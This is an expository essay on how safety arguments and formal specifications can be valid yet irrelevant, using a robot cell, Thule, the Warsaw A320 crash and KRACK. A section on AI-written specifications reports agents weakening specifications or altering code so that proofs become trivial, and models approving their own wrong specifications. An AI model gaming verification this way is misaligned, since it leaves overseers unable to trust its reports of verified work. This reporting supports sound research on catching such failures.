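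This is a good diagnosis of Lewis's argument, but engineers would have to check which kind of "or" they have every time they eliminate a possibility. Øgaard also doubts that relevance requires giving up disjunctive syllogism. He constructs a logic that satisfies variable sharing and Anderson and Belnap's use condition but still permits disjunctive syllogism as a rule, provided that a proof may use logical truths without listing them as premises. "A and (not A or B) implies B" isn't a logical truth in his system, because then "A and not A" would imply B even when the two share no variable.

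The alternatives also have drawbacks. Neil Tennant's Core Logic keeps disjunctive syllogism but limits how far we can chain valid arguments. That would be awkward in a safety case, where a claim established at one level is usually a premise at the next. Arithmetic built on relevance logic also lacks some theorems of ordinary arithmetic. A reviewer who only wants to find premises the argument doesn't need would probably not want to change the engineers' mathematics.

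### Schurz's separate test

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz keeps classical logic and treats relevance as a further test for valid arguments. In his 1991 account, a valid deduction is relevant if we cannot replace any part of its conclusion with an arbitrary formula and keep the deduction valid, since a part that we could replace with any formula contributes nothing.

Suppose the engineers put a gate across the cell's opening, with an interlock, a switch that lets the arm run only while it is closed. They then argue, "The interlock is closed, therefore the interlock is closed or no part is thrown." Writing *p* for "the interlock is closed" and *q* for "no part is thrown", we get

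*p*, therefore *p* or *q*

The argument is valid because the truth of *p* is enough to make "*p* or *q*" true. It stays valid if we replace *q* with "every part is thrown", which gives "the interlock is closed, therefore the interlock is closed or every part is thrown", or with "the moon is made of cheese". The words about thrown parts don't affect its validity, so the deduction fails Schurz's test. The other half of the conclusion does matter, since "the interlock is closed, therefore the moon is made of cheese or no part is thrown" is invalid.

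This argument meets Anderson and Belnap's conditions. The premise and conclusion share *p*, the proof uses its only premise, and their logics allow anyone to add "or *q*" to a statement. But the argument would mislead a reader, who sees thrown parts mentioned in the conclusion and may assume that the interlock is relevant to them. Schurz gives the example of someone who knows that a satellite will crash into the Atlantic and announces that it will crash into the Atlantic or into London. The announcement is true, but it would frighten Londoners for no reason.

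Assuming the conclusion and checking whether the hazard becomes less likely would also miss the problem. Suppose the gripper throws its part at 10% of stops and the interlock is closed at half of them, independently. The conclusion "the interlock is closed or no part is thrown" is then false at 5% of stops. Among the other 95%, the gripper throws a part about 5.3% of the time (5 stops in every 95), so someone who learned only that the conclusion was true would have reason to think a throw less likely. But the engineers believe the conclusion only because the interlock is closed, and the chance of a throw is still 10% when it is closed.

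Sometimes we have to replace the same statement in several places at once. In "the gripper will throw a part or it will not", replacing only one mention of the throw could make the conclusion false. But replacing both mentions with the same arbitrary statement always gives a logical truth, so Schurz's test catches this conclusion too.

If the premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so we can replace the entire conclusion and the argument will still be valid. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) automates a similar test for Lean proofs. Its checker replaces the real conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the most likely cause is contradictory premises. The check was added after contradictory premises were found in a statement about a mathematical function, even though a translation of that statement back into ordinary language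 had looked faithful. Because the checker examines one particular proof, it would probably not have found the contradictions in Rushby's axioms, which his proofs did not use. Pike's method of constructing something that satisfies all the axioms is better suited to finding them.

### Testing the premises

Schurz's test for premises, in its simplest version, removes each one and checks whether the conclusion still follows. An author could get around this by attaching an idle statement to a useful one, as in "the springs keep the jaws shut, and the manufacturer has been in business for thirty years". Removing that whole premise would break the argument. Schurz therefore also tests parts of premises by replacing them, and the remark about the manufacturer fails because the conclusion follows whatever replaces it.

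In premises, he replaces only one occurrence at a time. One example is the argument "the springs press hard enough; if the springs press hard enough, the part stays put; therefore the part stays put". If we replaced both occurrences of "the springs press hard enough" with "the moon is made of cheese", the argument would remain valid, and the test would wrongly reject a useful pair of premises. Replacing only one occurrence breaks the link between the premises.

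Whether a premise seems necessary can depend on how the premises are worded. For example, an argument might conclude that the springs press hard enough from the premises "the manufacturer has been in business for thirty years" and "if it has, the springs press hard enough". Both premises seem necessary. But in classical logic, the two together are equivalent to "the manufacturer has been in business for thirty years, and the springs press hard enough", and the conclusion follows from the second half alone. To address this, Schurz breaks premises down into their smallest informative parts before testing them. A reviewer can get much of the benefit by asking what evidence supports the "if" statement. If the only evidence is a measurement of the springs, the manufacturer's age is irrelevant.

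Schurz's approach also lacks some convenient properties. Two relevant steps can combine into an irrelevant argument, so a reviewer has to test the whole argument as well as its steps. For the full logic of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can list every relevant inference, because relevance depends on some other inference being invalid, and no procedure can always establish that. These limits matter less when relevance is a separate test than when it is built into the logic, because the engineers can keep reasoning classically whatever the test shows.

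In 2023 Schurz extended the idea beyond deduction. He proposed that relevance always means making a difference to whether some relation holds. When *a* stands in relation R to *b*, *a* is relevant if replacing it with something else can make the relation fail, and we can test *b* the same way. In a valid argument, R is the relation of following from the premises. The account also covers causes, explanations and probability, where a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of an outcome. One of his examples, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is the law that males who take birth control pills never get pregnant. The pills are irrelevant because the law remains true without them.

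### What the tests find in the robot cell

The original argument about hands passes every one of these tests. Its premises and conclusion share statements about hands and the arm, and the numbered proof used all the premises. Removing any of the engineers' four premises allows a hand to reach a moving arm while the other three remain true:

- Without the premise about the route, a worker could reach over the curtain.
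- Without the distance, the curtain could be 300 mm away, and a hand can cover 400 mm before the arm stops.
- Without the stopping time, the arm could stop too late, as in the earlier case of a 0.3-second stop.
- Without the speed limit, a hand could move at 3,000 mm per second and cover 600 mm in 0.2 seconds.

The conclusion also depends on the individual parts of the premises. If the arm stopped in time but restarted before the worker withdrew, it could still hit a hand. The premises would also not support the conclusion, "no hand reaches a moving arm", if we replaced any part of it. For instance, we cannot change "hand" to "tool", because the premises give no speed limit for a thrown tool.

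The table compares this argument with the defective ones. A "no" means that the test has found a fault.

| Argument | Can it be sound? | Do the premises share a variable with the conclusion? | Is every premise needed? | Is every part of the conclusion needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm was moving; it was not moving; so the gripper never throws a part | No | No | Yes | No |
| The fence is yellow; so the gripper will throw a part or will not | Yes | No | No | No |
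| The springs argument with the remark about the manufacturer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The interlock is closed; so the interlock is closed or no part is thrown | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cell is safe; so the cell is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot-cell argument about hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together, the tests catch contradictory premises, conclusions that are true by logic alone, premises that the conclusion does not need, and additions to the conclusion that the premises do not support. All these faults involve only the premises and the conclusion. The thrown part appears in neither, so changing the wording of the argument about hands will not reveal it.

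Schurz's wider account can describe what is missing if we take the relation to be "rules out". The conclusion about hands rules out a crushed hand, and it makes a difference, because "the fence is yellow" would not rule one out. The conclusion does not rule out a thrown part, but a reviewer has to think of thrown parts and know how the gripper behaves when the power fails to notice this.

The circular argument in the table also passes. Errol Martin and Robert Meyer devised a logic in which no statement implies itself, which makes circular arguments invalid, but it is extremely weak. Barrett and colleagues, who recommend writing AI safety cases with deductively valid steps, warn that such steps can still hide circularity or a key term with two meanings. A reader who understands the subject still has to check for both.

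The tests become more useful if the reviewer writes the conclusion about the hazard first. Under Schurz's test, a relevant conclusion cannot contain a concept that is missing from the premises. If the engineers used their four premises about hands to support "no thrown part injures anyone", a reviewer could see that no premise mentions thrown parts or anything that defines them. The argument would be either invalid or irrelevant, and the reviewer could send it back without checking the arithmetic.

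## Finding specifications that are satisfied trivially

Schurz's replacement test depends only on the wording of an argument. Engineers who use formal verification have a similar test for specifications that also depends on the system. Suppose the robot engineers write the requirement "whenever the curtain is broken in automatic mode, power is cut". They build a formal model of the controller, a set of states with rules for moving between them. They then run a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach, and it reports that the requirement holds.

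However, the formal model starts in manual mode, and the rule for turning the mode switch was left out by mistake. The model never enters automatic mode, so it never reaches a state that could violate the requirement. The requirement would still hold if the engineers deleted the relay that cuts the power. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is easy to overlook because of what model checkers report. When a model checker finds a violation, it prints a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the violation. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi observe in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that when a requirement holds, most tools stop without providing any further information.

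### Replacing part of the requirement

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa described a test for vacuity in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). They reported that about 20% of requirements typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. Both findings summarize the group's own experience checking real hardware, not a controlled count.

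Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the test to a wider class of formulas in 1999. Under their definition, a system satisfies a requirement vacuously if the requirement holds and at least one part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the model checker's verdict. *LASA* (2025) uses this definition to check security requirements that language models write for computer chips.

Nobody can try every replacement, but for a part that appears only once, a single replacement is enough. The robot engineers can write their requirement as

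G (automatic ∧ broken → cut)

where G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The test then goes as follows:

1. Check the original requirement. If it fails, there is an ordinary error to fix.
2. Pick one part and replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy.
3. Check the new requirement on the same formal model.
4. If it still holds, no other replacement could make it fail, so report the original as vacuous and name the part.
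5. If it fails, move on to the next part.

The table gives the results for the faulty formal model and for a corrected one that can enter automatic mode. In both models, a technician in manual mode may reach through the curtain with the power on.

| Replacement | What the new requirement means | Holds in the faulty formal model? | Holds in the corrected one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cut" becomes "false" | Nobody ever breaks the curtain in automatic mode | Yes | No |
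| "broken" becomes "true" | Power is always off in automatic mode | Yes | No |
| "automatic" becomes "true" | Power is off whenever the curtain is broken, in any mode | No | No |

The two "yes" answers expose the problem. In the corrected formal model, the counterexample to the first replacement is also useful because it shows somebody breaking the curtain in automatic mode, which lets the engineers watch the safeguard work.

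The test needs at most one extra check for each part of the formula. It becomes harder when the same part appears several times and must be replaced everywhere at once. For CTL, a common logic for such requirements, this version of the test is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A vacuity report can be a false alarm. If the controller cut the power in every mode, the third replacement would hold too, and the tool would report the requirement as vacuous. The cell would be fine, and the words "in automatic mode" would be unnecessary.

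The test can also miss a serious problem. Suppose the corrected formal model enters automatic mode only for a one-second self-test, with the arm parked. Somebody can break the curtain during that second, so all three replacements fail and the requirement passes the test, even though the engineers have proved nothing about production.

### Changing the assumptions or the system

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes vacuity detection as a kind of mutation in which engineers change the specification and check whether the system still satisfies the changed version. They can also leave the specification unchanged and examine everything else that went into the proof.

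They can start with the assumptions about workers and surroundings. If these contradict each other, as Rushby's clock axioms did, every requirement holds. A tool can look for a single run of the formal model that meets all the assumptions, and if there is none, the proof is worthless. Chockler and colleagues mention FormalCheck, a commercial tool that searches for conditions that never become true and tracks values that the check never used. In the faulty formal model, "automatic" would be one of these unused values.

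Assumptions can be consistent and still too strong. "Nobody breaks the curtain while the arm is moving" is consistent, because the hall might be empty, but it rules out the situation the curtain is for. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, warn that engineers can restrict the assumed environment so much that the system will not work in the real one. A consistency check won't reveal this, so somebody has to compare the assumptions with the real environment.

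Engineers can also deliberately break the system and check whether the specification still holds. Chockler and colleagues flip the value of one signal in one state. If the specification still holds, it does not cover that signal in that state. They also fix a signal at one value in every state. The robot engineers could fix the power at "on", as if the relay had welded shut. In the faulty formal model, the requirement would still hold even then. The changed signals have to be ones the system controls. The controller decides whether the power is on, but not whether a worker reaches in.

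A change may survive because the specification is incomplete or because the system contains something redundant. Safety engineers often add redundancy deliberately. For example, they may put two relays in series, each able to cut the power, so that the requirement still holds if either one is disabled. Someone therefore has to examine each surviving change individually.

### Finding what the proof needs

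Another approach is to find which parts of the formal model the proof depends on. Ghassabani and colleagues call a set of parts that is enough to prove a requirement an inductive validity core. The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove parts one at a time, retry the proof, and put a part back only if the proof fails. This is slow and may never finish, so their algorithm extracts a nearly minimal core from information the solver produces during the proof.

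In one of their examples, a program combines its input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The requirement is that the total never becomes negative. This requirement holds however the program combines the two numbers, so the core leaves that step out. For the faulty robot model, the core would contain only the rule that keeps the controller in manual mode. An engineer who expected to see the curtain and the relay would know at once that something was wrong.

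Cores can catch weak requirements that pass the vacuity test. Ghassabani and colleagues report seeing several such requirements in their verification work. But a requirement can have more than one minimal core. With two relays in series, one core contains relay A and another contains relay B. A reviewer who sees only the first core may think that relay B does nothing.

A core also shows only that the proof needs a line of the program, and most of what that line does may still be irrelevant to the proof. Todorov, Taha and Boulanger demonstrate this in *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking* with a program that takes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and returns a₁ if a₁ > 0 or a₂ < 0, and a₂ otherwise. They made 22 small changes to the program, such as replacing "or" with "exclusive or", and counted how many made a requirement fail.

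| Requirements | Does the core include every line? | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| The result is a₁ or a₂ | No | 5 of 22 |
| Also: if a₁ > 0, the result is a₁ | Yes | 14 of 22 |
| Also: if a₂ < 0, the result is a₁ | Yes | 16 of 22 |
| Also: if a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0, the result is a₂ | Yes | 22 of 22 |

With two requirements, the core already included the whole program, but a version that always returned a₁ would still have passed. Todorov and colleagues found that the proofs for an industrial cruise control program of 1,250 lines depended on every line, but the requirements detected only 39% of the changes to the program. Some of the undetected changes were in branches that no requirement covered.

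Detecting every change does not prove that a specification is good either, because mutation measures how closely the specification fits the program, and the program may be wrong. The four requirements in the table together restate the program. If the programmer had mistakenly typed a₂ < 0 instead of a₂ > 0, requirements copied from the program would contain the same mistake and would still detect all 22 changes.

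### When an AI system writes the specification

This matters more now that AI systems write programs together with specifications and machine-checked proofs. A specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the code may receive, and a postcondition, which must be true when the code finishes. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that any verifier will accept the postcondition "true". *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a postcondition that a list has at least zero elements, which is no more informative.

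Trivial specifications seem to be a small part of the problem. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small language model trained to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Only 4 of the specifications were trivial. Another 51 could not be verified, and 60 were weak, meaning they were true of the program but specified less than the reference specification did. Benchmarks also contain weak specifications. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) lists 16 problems with incomplete postconditions in the published benchmark CLEVER.

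Developers can catch some trivial specifications quickly. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes an audit of a system that generates verified Dafny code. The verifier had accepted some components whose postconditions mentioned nothing defined in the specification. The remedy was an automatic check that at least one postcondition refers to a term from the specification, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. However, the postcondition "the power is cut or it is not" would still pass if the specification defined "cut". Variable sharing in relevance logic has the same weakness, since a statement can mention the right subject without giving any information about it.

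Even when people supply the specification, an AI system may change it, or change the code to suit it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, marks the regions that an AI agent may edit and screens its additions for tricks that make proofs trivial. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers independently compared each output with the original and recorded whether the language model had strengthened or weakened the conditions.

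Weak specifications are harder to catch because they do constrain the program somewhat. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, then tested these specifications by running them on examples. A good specification accepts every valid input and correct output and rejects everything else. Many of the examples it should reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs.

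In one of their examples, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A postcondition that requires only a 20 at the reported position would also accept position 3. This postcondition rules out positions 0 and 4, so it isn't vacuous, but a verifier using it could certify a program that gives the wrong answer.

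Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the AI models tested, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Newer models would probably do better, so the more lasting result may be how much the scores depended on the tests. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the examples that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 57.8% to about 77%. So for nearly one problem in five, its specification accepted everything it should but also something it should not.

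These errors did not usually come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single correct answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote a working program for 153 of them.

Asking a language model to judge the specifications takes less work than collecting tests, but is less reliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong. Tests miss errors too, especially if nobody designs them to be difficult. In *Certified Program Synthesis*, testing on automatically generated inputs caught only 2 of the 7 wrong specifications that a language model had approved.

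### Specifications copied from faulty code

A detailed specification that is hard to satisfy can still be wrong because the AI system took it from a faulty program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of the programs, 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models wrote a specification for each program from its code and the problem description, without being told whether the program was correct. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

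Wang and colleagues classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs, whichever language model wrote it. Most of the other specifications contained syntax errors, failed verification for the wrong reason, or were too complicated to classify. The dangerous outcome, in which a wrong program passed, occurred in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 74 of those the specification was too weak to expose the bug, and in the other 111 the language model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into it.

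These figures are approximate because Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running up to 40 test cases on each, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgments. They also turned off the language models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. Still, the 111 copied specifications are a problem for the checks described earlier, because a specification that accurately describes a faulty program need not be vacuous and may detect every mutation of that program.

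Copying the code can even make a specification more likely to pass verification. When the programs were correct, specifications written from the code alone passed 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% when the language model also saw the problem's description. One task was to count the cells in a growing diamond shape, which the description defined step by step. GPT-5.5 turned that definition into a specification that the verifier could not prove. When it saw only the code, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof succeeded immediately. The formula was correct, but the proof showed only that the program computes its own formula, which is no evidence that the formula gives the right count.

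Wang and colleagues tried to reduce copying by having the language model work out the expected behaviour from the description before giving it the code. The model then revised its specification using feedback from the verifier and from a second language model acting as judge. The process could end with a failed verification if the judge accepted that the specification matched the description. The method raised the success rate on wrong programs from 24.95% to 29.49%. Most of the gain came from the revisions, but they slightly reduced GPT-5.5's score, possibly because feedback from a failed proof can lead the model to fit its specification to the faulty code.

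The robot engineers could borrow the idea of testing a specification on examples it should reject. They would write short histories of the cell and check whether each one satisfies the requirement about the curtain. If somebody breaks the curtain in automatic mode and the power stays on, the history violates the requirement, as it should. In another history, somebody breaks the curtain, the power goes off, the jaws open and the part hits the worker. This history satisfies the requirement because the power was cut. The engineers would then know that their specification permits the accident people at the plant are worried about, but only if somebody thought to write that history and the formal model includes a gripper.

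## Comparing the formal model with the world

If the robot engineers leave the gripper out of their formal model, no check within the model will reveal the omission, so somebody has to compare the model with the actual robot cell. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which opens with a false alarm, Brian Cantwell Smith argued that nobody had a theory of how such comparisons work.

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to Earth, which the designers had not predicted.

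### What a proof of correctness connects

Smith addressed a symposium on accidental nuclear war at a time when people were proposing systems in which computers would decide within seconds whether to launch. He asked whether we could sleep more easily if somebody proved all the programs in such systems correct, and he answered no.

Designers cannot put the whole world into a computer, so they work with a simplified model of it. A program that doses patients might include their weight but not their taste in music. The computer still acts on the real world, including everything the model leaves out. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle may not contain enough to trigger them. The designers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof of correctness establishes that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification.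 Because the proof connects two descriptions that share the same simplifications, Smith wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency" instead.

He drew this as a chain running from the computer to the model and from the model to the world. Logicians have a mathematical theory of how descriptions correspond to models, but he wrote that "we have no theory" of how models correspond to the world. A simulation does not help, because people build it from the same simplified picture. Somebody could have proved the Thule program correct without thinking of the moon, and the alarm would still have sounded.

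Smith doubted that care is enough, though more careful designers might have thought of the moon. He imagined a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. The buyer also doesn't want it to "fling projectiles out at high speed" when somebody opens the door, but would never think to write that down. The robot engineers left out the same requirement, although their machine does throw things.

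### How far the replies succeed

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer claimed that nobody can prove how a running program will behave, because it runs on a physical machine, which we know only through experience. The logician Jon Barwise replied a year later, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, that all applied mathematics has this limitation. Euclid's axioms are close to true of real lines and triangles, so his theorems are too. We can be justified in relying on such theorems without proving that the axioms fit the physical world.

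Barwise called treating a mathematical model as the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". Mathematicians do this harmlessly while looking for a proof, but they have to stop once they find it. He thought models of computers were better than most because people build computers and understand them well. A correct proof is therefore good evidence that a program will compute what its author intended.

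Barwise defended program verification against Fetzer, but he conceded most of what Smith said about Thule. He distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which has to carry out a task in the world. To make the system correct, engineers also need good models of its surroundings and users. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires. He also thought many so-called bugs are really situations nobody anticipated.

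His comparison with geometry is weaker for software than for surveying. He argued that if the axioms are nearly true and the world is continuous enough, the conclusions will be nearly true as well. But programs contain many thresholds, so a small error can make a large difference to what happens. If a program allows an aircraft to brake only when a wheel carries at least 6,300 kg, it will treat a load of 6,299 kg as though the aircraft were flying.

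Peter Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) attacked the argument more directly by denying that every specification relies on a simplified stand-in for the world. A one-tenth scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a stand-in, and it differs from the real aircraft in ways that might matter. But we can also describe some features of the real thing and leave out the rest, just as "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the pockets.

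Ladkin also used an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley, who criticised the theory that we perceive only ideas of objects and never the objects themselves. If that theory were true, nobody could check whether an idea resembled its object. Ladkin argued that designers who had access only to models would likewise be unable to tell a good model from a bad one. If they can sometimes tell, they must have some access to the world itself, which they can use to describe it directly in the specification.

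On his view, people can therefore prove some systems correct. When a program only has to compute the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, the requirement is itself mathematical, so it can't leave out a relevant fact about the world. If the hardware might break, engineers can prove that "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". If the system depends on its operators, engineers can prove that it behaves well as long as the operators do their part.

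These replies refute the claim that nobody can ever prove that a system does what people want, but they help less with hazards. The statement "the radar received a strong echo" was true at Thule, although it omitted that the echo came from the moon. Ladkin is right that an omission need not make a description false, but it can make a conclusion drawn from that description irrelevant to the danger. He accepts that for missile warning and drug dosing, nobody may be able to establish precisely that the requirements match what the users intend. His "either … or" also weakens the guarantee. "Either the relay has failed or the power is off" is easier to prove than "the power is off", but proving it does not protect a worker when the relay fails.

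### Writing down assumptions about the world

Smith's missing theory is still missing, although the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a condition for situations that nobody foresaw. The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave did something more modest. They gave engineers a place to write down what they are assuming about the world, so that somebody can check it. Their scheme separates:

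- the requirement, R, which describes what the customer wants to be true in the world;
- the domain assumptions, E, which describe how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does;
- the specification, S, which describes what the machine must do, using only events and states that it shares with the world.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

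E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts E and S can derive R without learning anything else about the world. The programmers are responsible for S, and somebody who knows the surroundings has to be for E.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate the scheme with a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that the number of entries never exceed the number of coins. The computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect an entry. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The engineers know that every entry follows its own push and that nobody can push a locked barrier. They can therefore aim for

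entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The first inequality is a domain assumption. The computer can ensure the second by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, provided the lock engages before the next visitor can push.

If a boy climbs over the barrier, he enters without pushing it, so the domain assumption is false and the zoo loses a coin. The program still meets its specification. A reviewer who compared only the program and the specification would find nothing wrong, but one who also had the list of assumptions could check how high the barrier is.

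Domain assumptions are hard to get right. Jackson notes that almost any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. The assumptions must also describe the world after the machine is installed, when people may behave differently. For example, workers tired of stoppages may start reaching around the light curtain.

The terms in a formal model also need careful definition. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "valve shut" meant in terms of the valve itself. He proposes defining each basic term by something people can reliably observe.

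At Thule, the requirement would have been that the station raises an alarm only when missiles are coming. Under the specification, the computer would have raised one when the echoes fit certain patterns, and the domain assumption would have been that only missiles produce such echoes. The proof that Smith imagined covers only the program and the specification, so its conclusion would have been true but too narrow to establish the requirement. Proving the requirement would also have depended on the assumption about echoes, which was false because the moon produced them too.

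For the robot cell, let R state that no thrown part injures anyone, and let S state that the controller cuts the power when somebody interrupts the light curtain. If the engineers include in E the fact that the jaws open without power, they can deduce that the gripper will release its part whenever somebody reaches in while the arm is carrying one. They cannot derive R, but they find the hazard by trying. This works only if somebody writes down the fact about the jaws.

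### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from its engines, and ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Using reverse thrust or ground spoilers in the air could be disastrous, so the aircraft's computers allow them only when sensors indicate that it has landed. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), reverse thrust required both main landing-gear legs to be compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kg each. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

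The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | The right main wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | The crew has selected full reverse thrust |
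| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | The left leg registers as compressed |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | The spoilers are fully open |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | The engines reach full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | The aircraft leaves the runway |

The investigators give two incompatible accounts of what delayed the wheel brakes, but they are clear about the spoilers and reverse thrust. The aircraft used 755 m of runway in the nine seconds before the left landing gear leg registered. They estimate it would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop.

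That does not prove the delay caused the crash. Ladkin (1996), in *The X-31 and A320 Warsaw Crashes*, reports an analysis by Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear. Leyman concluded that at this approach speed the wings produced too much lift for the landing gear legs to compress, and that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even if its tyres had not been sliding on water. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but the design awkwardly had the computers keep them closed until the weight was on the wheels.

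The software did what its authors had specified. Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, sums up the accident as "Correctness != Safety", where "!=" is a programmer's way of writing "does not equal". He paraphrases the original requirement as a ban on using these devices unless the aircraft is on the ground. For reverse thrust, we can reconstruct the argument in Jackson and Zave's terms:

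- **R:** Reverse thrust never operates in the air.
- **E:** In the air, the two legs never both carry 6,300 kg.
- **S:** The computers allow reverse thrust only when both legs carry 6,300 kg.

Nothing that happened at Warsaw contradicts this argument, because its conclusion concerns a different hazard from running off the runway. To address an overrun, the engineers would also need to require that the crew can use reverse thrust promptly after landing. That requirement depends on a different domain assumption, that both legs will carry 6,300 kg soon after the aircraft touches the runway. The assumption was false at Warsaw, where the legs did not both carry that load until nine seconds after touchdown.

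Warsaw is a case of a false premise if the safety argument is judged by the purpose of a braking system, which is to stop the aircraft. Any argument that the system was fit for this purpose had to include the assumption about landing, which was false. If the engineers claimed only that reverse thrust would stay off in flight, the problem was instead that their conclusion was too narrow.

Airbus could defend the more careful claim that the aircraft brakes properly if the crew lands within the limits in its manuals. Ladkin recommends this kind of conditional claim for systems with human operators. The Warsaw accident does not refute it, because the tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots and the limit was 10. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw put the crew's decisions first among the causes and the design second, and found that the pilots could still have abandoned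 the landing. Leyman likewise argued that nobody can build an aircraft to tolerate every departure from its limits.

The conditional claim may well be the right one for deciding who was responsible, but it is less useful for deciding whether passengers are safe, because crews sometimes land too fast. This crew's manual even allowed an extra 20 knots in wind shear if the runway was long enough, but gave no method for calculating the extra length needed.

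The investigators recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override for the spoilers and reverse thrust. An override would help a crew in this situation, but it would also let a pilot operate the spoilers or reverse thrust in the air by mistake. As with the robot's stopping time, the engineers would have to check both requirements again.

### A Wi-Fi proof that survived the attack

The attack on Wi-Fi known as KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack", left everything that researchers had proved intact. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this four-way handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how somebody within radio range could read traffic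 anyway:

1. The phone receives the third message, replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts sending encrypted data. It encrypts each packet using the key and a counter, and no counter value should ever occur twice with the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point gets no reply, so it sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its counter.
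4. The phone encrypts new packets with counter values that it has already used.

The key and the counter value together determine a string of bits, K, which the phone combines with the message using "exclusive or", written ⊕. If it encrypts two messages, m₁ and m₂, with the same K, the attacker can combine the results:

(m₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ K) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

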